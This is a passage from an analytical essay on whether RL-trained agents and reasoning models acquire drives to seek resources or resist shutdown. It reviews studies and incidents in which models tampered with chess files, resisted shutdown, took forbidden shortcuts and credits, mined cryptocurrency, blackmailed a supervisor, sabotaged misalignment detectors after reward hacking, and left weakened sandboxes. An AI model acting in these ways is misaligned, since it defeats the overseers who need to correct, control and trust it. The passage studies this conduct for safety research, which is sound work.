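Novel behavior alone is weak evidence that an agent has worked out a reason for it. In one variation, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, which no training level had allowed. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, although it had never been rewarded for doing so. It went through even though the critic, a second network used in training to estimate future reward, gave its highest estimate just before the wall. Nothing suggests that the agent worked out a reason to go through, and it had simply extended a habit of moving right.

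The goal an agent learns depends heavily on which features occur together in training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning on the new levels with no reward information from them and still came to pursue the coin.

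Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues comes closer to resource-seeking. A maze contains keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up a key and earns a reward, while picking up a key earns nothing. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

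Suppose the last chest is 5 steps away, collecting the surplus keys adds 20 steps, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. Opening the chest at once is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and collecting the keys first reduces this to 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.07. The agent could see the keys and chests, so it had the information it needed to stop collecting keys. It fails the devaluation test because it hoarded them anyway. The hoarding was a reinforced habit, but in the training levels it would have looked the same as the behaviour of an agent that understood what keys are for.

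### A target inside the maze network

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to guide a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) examined one that had been trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 corner. In about 5,000 test mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and that corner, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. Three distances in the maze predicted its choice with 82% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which mattered even after they controlled for path length. They concluded that the network had several goals and that the surroundings determined which one it pursued.

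About halfway through the network's layers, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese's position on a 16-by-16 grid. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, even past the real cheese. But some places were hard to steer the mouse to, and moving the actual cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must track it too.

By the causal test, this is good evidence that an internal target steers the policy. The network therefore has a reinforced goal of the kind a planner would need, and it pursues that goal in places where reaching it never earned reward. But the experiment provides no example of a means derived from the goal. Although the mouse's destinations and routes were often new, training had rewarded going to cheese, and walking is the only means the game offers.

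### Hide-and-seek

Unrewarded means play a larger part in the hide-and-seek games of *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Two teams play in a simulated world with walls, ramps and boxes. For the first 40% of each 240-step episode, the seekers cannot move and nobody receives reward. At each later step, the hiders get a reward of 1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. Agents can grab objects or lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. They get no reward for touching objects.

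After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. Some 10 million episodes later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building their shelter. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But by 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which the simulated physics happened to allow. The hiders then learned to lock every unused box as well.

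Later reward can reinforce locking a ramp during the unrewarded phase, even though taking control of objects so that a rival can't use them looks like a drive for resources. The last 144 steps of an episode count toward reward. The hiders collect 144 if the shelter holds throughout those steps and 0 if seekers see them for half of that time, so locking a ramp beforehand can make a large difference to their reward.

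Each strategy was new when an agent first tried it, but by the time it was reliable, reward had followed it many times. The long delays also suggest trial and error. A planner with a good model of the game could have locked the ramps as soon as seekers began to use them, but these agents needed about 10 million more episodes. Reward therefore seems to have reinforced the locking, although nobody examined whether the finished policies also predict what a seeker would do with an unlocked ramp. An experiment could pair the trained hiders with seekers that can't climb and test whether the hiders leave the ramps alone without further training.

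### What many attempts reveal

The strong claim is harder to test in language models because they can already do a great deal before they are trained with reward. A *base model* has only learned to predict text. Developers then often train it by reinforcement on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether this second stage teaches the model new methods or makes it use its existing ones more often.

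Much of the dispute is about a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has about a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Suppose a test consists of two problems, and the base model solves each of them 5% of the time. After training, the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 (the average chance of success on a single attempt) has risen from 5% to 45%, but its pass@128 (the average chance of at least one success in 128 attempts) has fallen from 99.9% to 50%.

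*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across several model families and kinds of task. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. On a hard mathematics test, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained counterpart could. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training methods draw on reasoning the base model already has.

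Lucky guesses don't explain much of the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had answered correctly at least once, and for 24 of 25, at least one solution was sound. Programming tests, which are difficult to pass by guessing, showed the same trend. They found that a model can gain methods by learning from a stronger model's written solutions, but left open whether much longer training by reward would change the result.

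*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces part of the loss to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. On these problems, training can commit the model to one approach and remove the rarer ones that sometimes worked.

The difference between a base model and its trained version can also be small. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a small model whose pass@1 on 120 problems from a mathematics competition had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% with training. They let the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next words differed. This changed about 4% of the text and raised the base model's score to 18.4%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised its score to 13.2%. According to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue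 From Training Data* (2026), setting the first two tokens of a response can bring a base model close to its trained counterpart.

However, changing a few words can change everything that follows. With the substitutions, the base model's solutions became almost twice as long. So training changed few individual choices, but it may still have changed the method a lot.

Even if reward only selects among existing methods, the strong claim is doubtful for language models, because a base model's abilities come from text, not from reward. That text may have described how to rent a server or copy a file, even if reward never favoured either. If the model later does one of these things for the first time, the act has never been reinforced. The model need not have derived it either, since it may be imitating the text.

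### Building new methods from old ones

Other experiments suggest that reward can teach a model new skills as well as select among those it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a language model a set of invented functions that transform strings of letters. They then rewarded it for correctly predicting the result of applying two functions in a row. It learned to handle pairs it had never seen and chains longer than any in the reward training. Training it to predict the next word on the same data did not have this effect. The skill also carried over to a different task, where the model had learned the individual operations but had never been trained to combine them.

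Reward for single functions did not teach the model to combine them. In a shorter account of the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that pass@k comparisons make training look weaker than it is if the base model already does well on the tasks when given many attempts.

Other papers have found narrower limits. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by reward on two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both, and scored near zero in most tests that called for a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had first studied worked examples of two-part chained problems learned through reward to solve chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reward brought no improvement, even though the model had each of the separate skills. The paper notes that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

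The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because an update needs some successful attempts to reinforce. If a model finds a solution once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a success, and a group of 512 has a 40% chance. This may be why the model in *BroRL* (2025) had stopped improving with 16 attempts per problem but improved again with 512. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reward alone left a model below 3% accuracy on chains of four string functions. When a warm-up on composed examples first raised accuracy to 40–48%, reward then raised it to 50–61%. Reward for partial progress can also help. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes how it raised one behaviour from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, where reward for complete success had failed.

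In the most informative experiment, the researchers knew everything the model had learned before reward training. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model from scratch on an invented grammar with rules such as "replace ae with c" and "replace bc with a". They gave it long strings to reduce to a single letter and rewarded it only if it arrived at the right one. The model could not reduce the harder strings one rule at a time within the length allowed, so it needed shortcuts. For example, it could combine the two rules above and turn bae directly into a.

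On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems with 1,024 attempts each. After training by reward, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Because the researchers knew all the rules, they could check every step, and they found that the model had acquired a set of valid shortcuts and used them repeatedly. These shortcuts never became established if the model's earlier training had shown reductions only as isolated steps rather than in sequences.

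Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with an ordinary language model that simplified logical circuits. The training problems required two kinds of shortcut. The trained model also used a third, which nobody had shown it and no training problem required. It replaced "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with X, which is valid because anything exclusive-or itself is false. It did this correctly in 7 of 9 test circuits, while the model before reward training never did. The shortcut may still have been rewarded, since the model might have tried it on some training circuit. But the result is hard to explain if the policy only repeats particular rewarded steps. The model seems to have learned a more general operation, removing parts of a circuit that have a constant value, and applied it to a new case.

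Neither side's evidence refutes the other's. In principle, a base model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so it would produce any solution with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on realistic numbers of attempts. A method that the base model would find once in a billion attempts is new for practical purposes, even if training built it from steps the model already had.

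### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Large models have since done far more than find small shortcuts. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, the model used standard tools from algebraic number theory, which the mathematicians involved had thought far-fetched for such a problem. The obvious way to apply these tools only leads back to Erdős's own bound. The model applied them in a new way, keeping the scale fixed and moving to richer and richer number systems.

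The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on October 6 with 371 other results, is a stronger example. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find solutions even slightly better than those a standard method guarantees. NP-hard roughly means as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Proofs in this area often use a code, a redundant way of writing information that a test can check by reading only a few places. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. She wrote that this proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built recursively and unlike the codes researchers had used before. She still thought a proof with a more natural code might exist.

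Lean verified the proof, which is the kind of check that the false proofs from DeepSeek's prover would have failed. The code also passes the novelty test more clearly than most, because no one had published it and the model could not have copied it from its training data. Earlier reward could not have selected it either, unless the system kept training while it worked on this problem, as AlphaProof does on its hardest problems.

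The construction probably consists of familiar steps, each of which training may have reinforced, but that isn't enough to defend the strong claim. A plan to obtain more computing time would also consist of familiar steps, such as reading a file and sending a request. If a policy can combine such steps in an order that was never rewarded, because the result serves its goal, it can use derived means. The proof is strong evidence that AI systems can do this in mathematics, though it doesn't show how much of the ability came from reward and how much from reading.

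### Why a new proof is not a new drive

Inventing a code requires mathematical knowledge and extensive search, but search is only one of the four conditions for deriving a drive. A system could be extremely good at inventing codes without ever considering where its computing time comes from.

The condition about the goal can be easy to meet, because some resources would help with the current problem. Suppose a model has ten hours to find a proof and a 40% chance of success. It could spend one hour trying to get a second machine, which would raise its chance to 60% if it got the machine and lower it to 38% if it didn't. An explicit planner that knew these figures would try if the chance of getting the machine was above about 9%, because 0.38 + 0.22 × 0.09 ≈ 0.40. A trained model would try for the same reason only if it treated getting the machine as one of its options, and the code for the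 Unique Games proof doesn't show whether it would.

Training also gives a model much more practice at inventing solutions in mathematics than at inventing ways to use computers, accounts and permissions. Mathematics problems constantly require new combinations of steps, so reward can reinforce a general habit of trying combinations and checking them. The smaller experiments give conflicting evidence on whether that habit would transfer to computers, accounts and permissions. Yuan and colleagues found that skill at combining operations carried over to a task where the model knew only the separate operations. A language model knows a lot about computers from text, so by analogy it knows the separate operations there too. However, the results in *OMEGA* and *Select and Improve* suggest that this knowledge is often not enough.

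Neither the games nor the proofs, therefore, show a derived drive. The agents that hoarded keys and locked boxes were collecting or controlling resources, but they had learned to do so from reward. The Unique Games proof used a means that had probably never been rewarded, but that means was a piece of mathematics, not a resource. Evidence of a derived drive would have to show a policy collecting or controlling resources without having been rewarded for it. For example, a prover might move its work to a larger machine without instructions or any history of reward for doing so, and stop as soon as it learned that the larger machine was no faster. Even then, the behaviour would count as a drive only if the prover did similar things in many other situations.

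## Whether general reasoning models seek resources or resist shutdown

A general reasoning model is a language model trained, partly by reward, to work through a problem in writing before it answers or acts. Unlike a chess network, it has been trained on text about computers, money and shutdowns, and developers often let it run commands on a real machine. During a long task, it can therefore meet all four conditions for deriving a drive: a goal that extends far enough ahead, a model of the world that includes itself, an action that affects its survival or resources, and enough search to connect them.

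General reasoning models have resisted shutdown and taken resources in tests, and there are four main explanations. A model may work out that doing so helps with its task. Training may have rewarded similar acts. The model may be copying what people and fictional machines do in the text it has read. Or it may have learned to cheat in training and then begun to misbehave more widely. More than one explanation can apply to the same act, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when the task, the training or the instructions change.

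### A losing game and a shutdown notice

In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested what models do when they are told to win at chess and can't. *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, by Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, reports the results. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), the models played the chess program Stockfish from a losing position. In a substantial fraction of trials, reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek's R1, changed the recorded position or other files instead of losing. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried this only after an explicit hint that normal play would not work.

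A model whose goal is to win has a reason to change the board when it can't win by playing, so the result is consistent with the model working out from its task that it should cheat. This also explains why the hint matters, since a model that reasons at length is more likely to find the option without help. But developers also train reasoning models on many tasks whose results a program checks, and such training can reward cheating, as it did with Meituan's theorem prover. We therefore can't tell from the comparison whether these models cheated because they searched further or because training had rewarded cheating.

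In a later Palisade study, described in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of math problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

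How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on their instructions. When the prompt told them to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt said the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. It fell to 2% when the prompt said shutdown took priority over every other instruction. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade suggested survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions as possible reasons for the resistance, but thought they could not fully explain it.

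Google DeepMind's interpretability team replied that ambiguity explains much of the behaviour in this test, because the user asks the model to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown but doesn't say which matters more. The team built a similar test and counted a model as complying only if it let the shutdown happen at once. Without advance warning, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of runs. When the prompt warned it about the shutdown and told it to comply, it did so in 84%. When the prompt also said that the shutdown took precedence and explained how to let it happen, Gemini complied in all of 1,000 runs. With the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid the shutdown. All three models still complied when told that a newer model would replace them.

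The team also moved the shutdown to the end, after the model had submitted its answers. All three models then complied every time, without any special instruction about priorities. This resembles the devaluation test, because the resistance disappeared without retraining once staying on no longer helped with the task. A model that valued its survival for its own sake would have had as much reason to resist after the task as during it, although a weak preference for survival might have given way to the instruction to shut down.

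The result is consistent with a model resisting shutdown to complete its task, but Gemini's written reasoning suggests another possibility. In a third of the runs where it didn't comply immediately, its reasoning included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. When Gemini was warned in advance, there were fewer such runs, but the share was 89%. A model that interprets the message as a puzzle may bypass it because it infers that the user wants it to.

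The reply is more reassuring if only a lasting drive would be dangerous. If models resist shutdown only for the sake of a task, a user can tell them plainly that the shutdown takes priority, and in these tests that worked. But a system could resist often without any lasting wish to survive, by working out afresh in each task that staying on helps. Across enough tasks, this would amount to a derived drive. An instruction about shutdown also doesn't cover other steps that would help with a task, such as taking a colleague's computing budget, and nobody can list them all in advance.

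Thorstad adds that the study covered a single task in which resisting did no serious harm, and that most of the resistance that remained when models were plainly told to allow shutdown came from one of the thirteen models. He therefore considers the study some evidence that leading models resist shutdown in some situations, but weak evidence that they would do so when a catastrophe was at stake.

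### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

A stronger test of derivation would vary only how useful the forbidden means is. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) did this with ten models and seven ordinary computer tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or finishing an analysis before a machine shuts down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or interfering with the controls that would shut the machine down. The prompt never mentioned the shortcut. Each model did every task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs.

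The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The rates varied a lot between conditions, each of which covered 210 runs:

| Shortcut | Situation | Share of runs in which models took it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Official procedure works | 1.9% |
| Forbidden | Official procedure works, success is critical | 1.9% |
| Forbidden | Official procedure can't complete the task | 17.6% |
| Vague rules | Official procedure works | 6.7% |
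| Permitted | Shortcut helps with the task | 8.1% |
| Permitted | Shortcut doesn't help | 0.5% |

The last two rows are close to a devaluation test, because permission is the same in both and only the usefulness of the shortcut differs. The models almost never took the shortcut when it was useless. Blocking the official procedure, which made the shortcut necessary, had the largest effect. A review of the logs confirmed 83 cases in which a model took a shortcut to complete the task. In most of them, the model had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened a document that stated the limits before it crossed them.

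This is the best evidence that the models derived their behavior from the task, because they chose a means according to what it would achieve. But a learned rule such as "when the normal way fails, try whatever else is available" would produce much the same pattern, and training on difficult tasks could reinforce that rule. An agent that weighed the harm of breaking a rule against the value of success should also break it more often when success matters more, but telling the models that success was critical made no difference. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

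The models behaved differently under the same incentives. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. When scaling down services left a budget 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GPT-5.5 could surely work out that the credits would help. So being able to identify a useful means isn't enough to make a model use it, and the other priorities it learned in training must matter too.

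### What reward adds

If reward training produces derived or reinforced drives, they should become more common as training goes on. He et al. (2025) built InstrumentalEval to test whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely than others to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 tasks test a model for six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, breaking into computer systems, copying itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to share its developers' aims, and deception. A second language model classifies each response by whether it contains instrumental reasoning. Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of reward, however, because they usually also differ in size, training data and other aspects of training.

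*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) avoided this problem by giving the same test to 16 saved versions of one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. After the model was trained on example responses, 25% of its answers contained such reasoning. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised the share to 38%. During the next stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the share reached 46% after 200 steps, then fell to 22% by step 800 and 12% in the finished model. In a larger model of the same family, the share was also lower in the finished version (22%) than in the version trained on examples (36%).

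Reward on checkable problems therefore didn't steadily increase this kind of reasoning, and there was less of it at the end of training than at the start. But the evidence is thin. In the smaller model, the drop was ten tasks out of 76. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of responses on average, and on 55% near the peak. The researchers also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, so if later versions reasoned at greater length, some of their answers may have stopped before they reached a plan. And the test scores what a model writes about a scenario, which may differ from what it does with real tools.

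Reward can also unintentionally reinforce talk of survival. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained small models to give both good answers that expressed a bias and poor answers that did not. Judges then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reward model learned from the rankings. The reward model came to favour the bias as well as the quality, because a ranking shows which answer is better but not why.

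Reinforcement learning raised the share of answers with a harmless bias, use of the word "AI", from 19% to almost 100%. For self-preservation, requests for resources and a wish for better reasoning, Hahm and colleagues used a simpler method, picking the highest-scoring of up to 16 answers, and all three also became more common. In the experiment with the word "AI", the bias did not grow when they removed the link between bias and quality. Turner makes the same point with the red object, which an agent may come to seek because it always accompanies the reward. A reinforced drive could arise by accident in this way, but the researchers created the link on purpose, and ordinary training may contain no link as strong.

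Ordinary training is more likely to reward persistence. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had overstepped their limits in internal use and testing and had, in one case, compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) attributes this to three causes: the persistence that makes a model useful on long tasks, a tendency to forget instructions during long runs, and tests that failed to catch either problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models in that case were working under reduced safeguards and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks.

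A policy that earns reward by continuing after a failed attempt may learn to keep trying to get past every obstacle, including one that its developers put there deliberately. Reinforcement would then have produced a habit with some of the same effects as a drive that a planner derives from its goal. OpenAI also found that training the model to remember its instructions kept its behaviour acceptable for longer. This suggests that some of the unacceptable behaviour came from losing track of a rule rather than from deciding that the rule mattered less than the goal.

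### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), by an Alibaba team, reports resource-seeking during the training of ROME, a language model that learned to carry out programming and other computer tasks, partly by reinforcement. The company's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. The team at first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder, but the violations recurred over several runs, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

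According to the team, the agent had probed internal networks, opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer and diverted processors from training to mine cryptocurrency. No one had prompted it to do any of this, and the tasks didn't require it. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers responded by tightening restrictions. They also created training examples in which an agent has similar opportunities but acts safely.

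The team calls the events "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but it doesn't identify a goal that the mining served. It is hard to argue that ROME derived the mining from its task, because mining earns money, which doesn't help an agent fix a program, and uses up processors that might. To derive the mining, ROME would have needed another goal that money would serve and a way to access the money later. The team's account contains no evidence of either.

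Reinforcement doesn't explain it easily either. If mining doesn't affect how often the agent completes its tasks, the updates that follow it cancel out on average. Chance could still reinforce it for a while. An agent that completes 60% of its tasks and mines in only three episodes has a 22% chance of completing all three, and training would then make mining more likely. But if that had happened, mining should have become more frequent during a run, and the team found no clear pattern over time.

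Imitation is at least as plausible an explanation. Computer security reports often describe programs that take over servers to mine cryptocurrency, and a language model with access to a server may continue a familiar sequence of commands without any purpose of its own. The team doesn't report how often this happened, so it could have been in one episode in a hundred or one in a million. The rarer it was, the less it needs any explanation beyond an agent trying a great many things.

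### Copying from text

Human writing contains many characters who fight to survive and many machines that refuse to be switched off. A model that learns to predict this text might act the same way in a similar situation.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) shows that models can learn self-preserving behavior through imitation alone. The researchers trained models on written examples in which an assistant treats its continued operation as worth preserving. When the assistant in these examples faces replacement, it points to concrete losses, such as unfinished work and what it has learned about its users. The researchers then tested the trained models in 36 new scenarios, each a conversation of up to eight turns with another model. In one, a user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident, but the model recommended keeping itself available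 during a coming migration because of its experience with the system. A judge gave this 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, although the model neither refused the request nor deceived anyone.

A disposition like this could appear across many situations, and so count as a drive, even though reward didn't reinforce it and the model didn't derive it. A model may therefore preserve itself in many different settings without having worked out the value of surviving. But the experiment used examples written for the purpose, so it doesn't show how strong an effect ordinary text has.

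An experiment by Anthropic gives some reason to think that the effect is real. As Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The threat could have been a means to finish its work. But Anthropic found that most of the models it tested still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the system due to replace them had the same aims as they did. A planner would then have had little to protect, but the scenario still resembled a thriller. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning about what was good for the company, and doubts about whether the situation was real.

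### From cheating to sabotage

The fourth explanation is that training rewards cheating, and other misconduct comes with it. The main study is *Natural Emergent Misalignment From Reward Hacking In Production RL*, which Anthropic and Redwood Research published in November 2025. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by thezvi, describes its design and results. The researchers gave a base model information on how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks that Anthropic uses for its real models. The model learned to cheat, as they had expected.

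When the model learned to cheat on its programming tasks, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting its misalignment. Cheating here led to acts that would not have earned any reward on the programming tasks, whereas in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* milder cheating had led to more serious cheating.

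The researchers then added a line to the training prompt presenting this kind of cheating as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but its other behaviour stayed close to what it had been before. Removing examples of cheating from the training data did not help, but making the tasks impossible to cheat on did. Safety training on ordinary conversations improved the model's behaviour in conversation but left it misaligned in more complex work with tools.

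Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced the main findings with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so the model had to cheat to pass. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They then measured misalignment in staged situations, two of which concern control and influence. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that monitors it. In the other, an AI trading assistant would gain a larger role if it framed a human colleague for breaking the rules.

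The models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. Those trained with a prompt that called the cheating acceptable scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny also trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents meant to teach it this view in advance. Its answers then presented cheating favorably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models that learned to cheat without the documents.

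Models learned to cheat and were rewarded for it both with and without the extra line permitting it, yet they behaved very differently elsewhere, so the effect of the reward depended on how the prompt framed the cheating. A natural explanation is that cheating against someone's wishes goes together with other misconduct in human text, so training a model to cheat makes other misconduct more likely. The connection is weaker if the prompt permits the cheating. This explanation combines reward with imitation of text, and it doesn't require the model to calculate that blackmail or sabotage would serve a goal.

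Inoculation prompting may be less reliable than these results suggest. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide the misconduct so that it reappears only in certain contexts. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected to optimistic readings of the Anthropic study in an exchange that thezvi quotes. He argued that changing the instructions may stop cheating from spreading, but that a model could still take power from people because doing so served its goals. If he is right, the experiments explain one source of such behaviour but do not address derived drives.

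### A steep fall between Claude models

If derivation from the task were the whole story, more capable models should break rules more often, because they find more ways to do it and see more clearly what it would achieve. Figures from Anthropic point the other way. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports tests in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and a model could solve most of the problems only by leaving it. The figures are the shares of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside:

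| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 was at least as able as the other models to find a way around the rules. Anthropic calls it the company's most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. In a test on 1,829 known security flaws, it rediscovered 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5, and Mozilla reported that it roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches for flaws in Firefox. Greater capability therefore went with less rule-breaking, even though obeying the rules usually meant failing the task.

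The obvious explanation is a change in training, which is consistent with the large differences between developers' models in *Instrumental Choices*. Capability still matters, because a model can't use an exit it can't find. OpenAI noted that its earlier models gave up at obstacles that its more persistent model got past. But among models that can all find the exit, training seems to influence how often they use it more than capability does. It isn't clear from the figures which part of the training was responsible, since successive models differ in many ways.

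Awareness of being tested weakens the inference. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In the worst case, the model is as willing to break rules as before. If it still goes outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios it believes are real, and in none of those it believes are tests, it would have to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios for the overall rate to fall to 3.1%.

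Opus 5.5 is some evidence against the worst case. It voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2 but had almost the same rate, so suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole fall, unless Opus 5.5 had suspicions it didn't voice. If the fall is real, training may have made the models less inclined to look for a way out, or it may have given them a stronger preference for staying inside that overrides what they find, as a preference for quiet moves overrode Leela's sacrifices. The figures count only what the models did, so we can't tell from them which happened.
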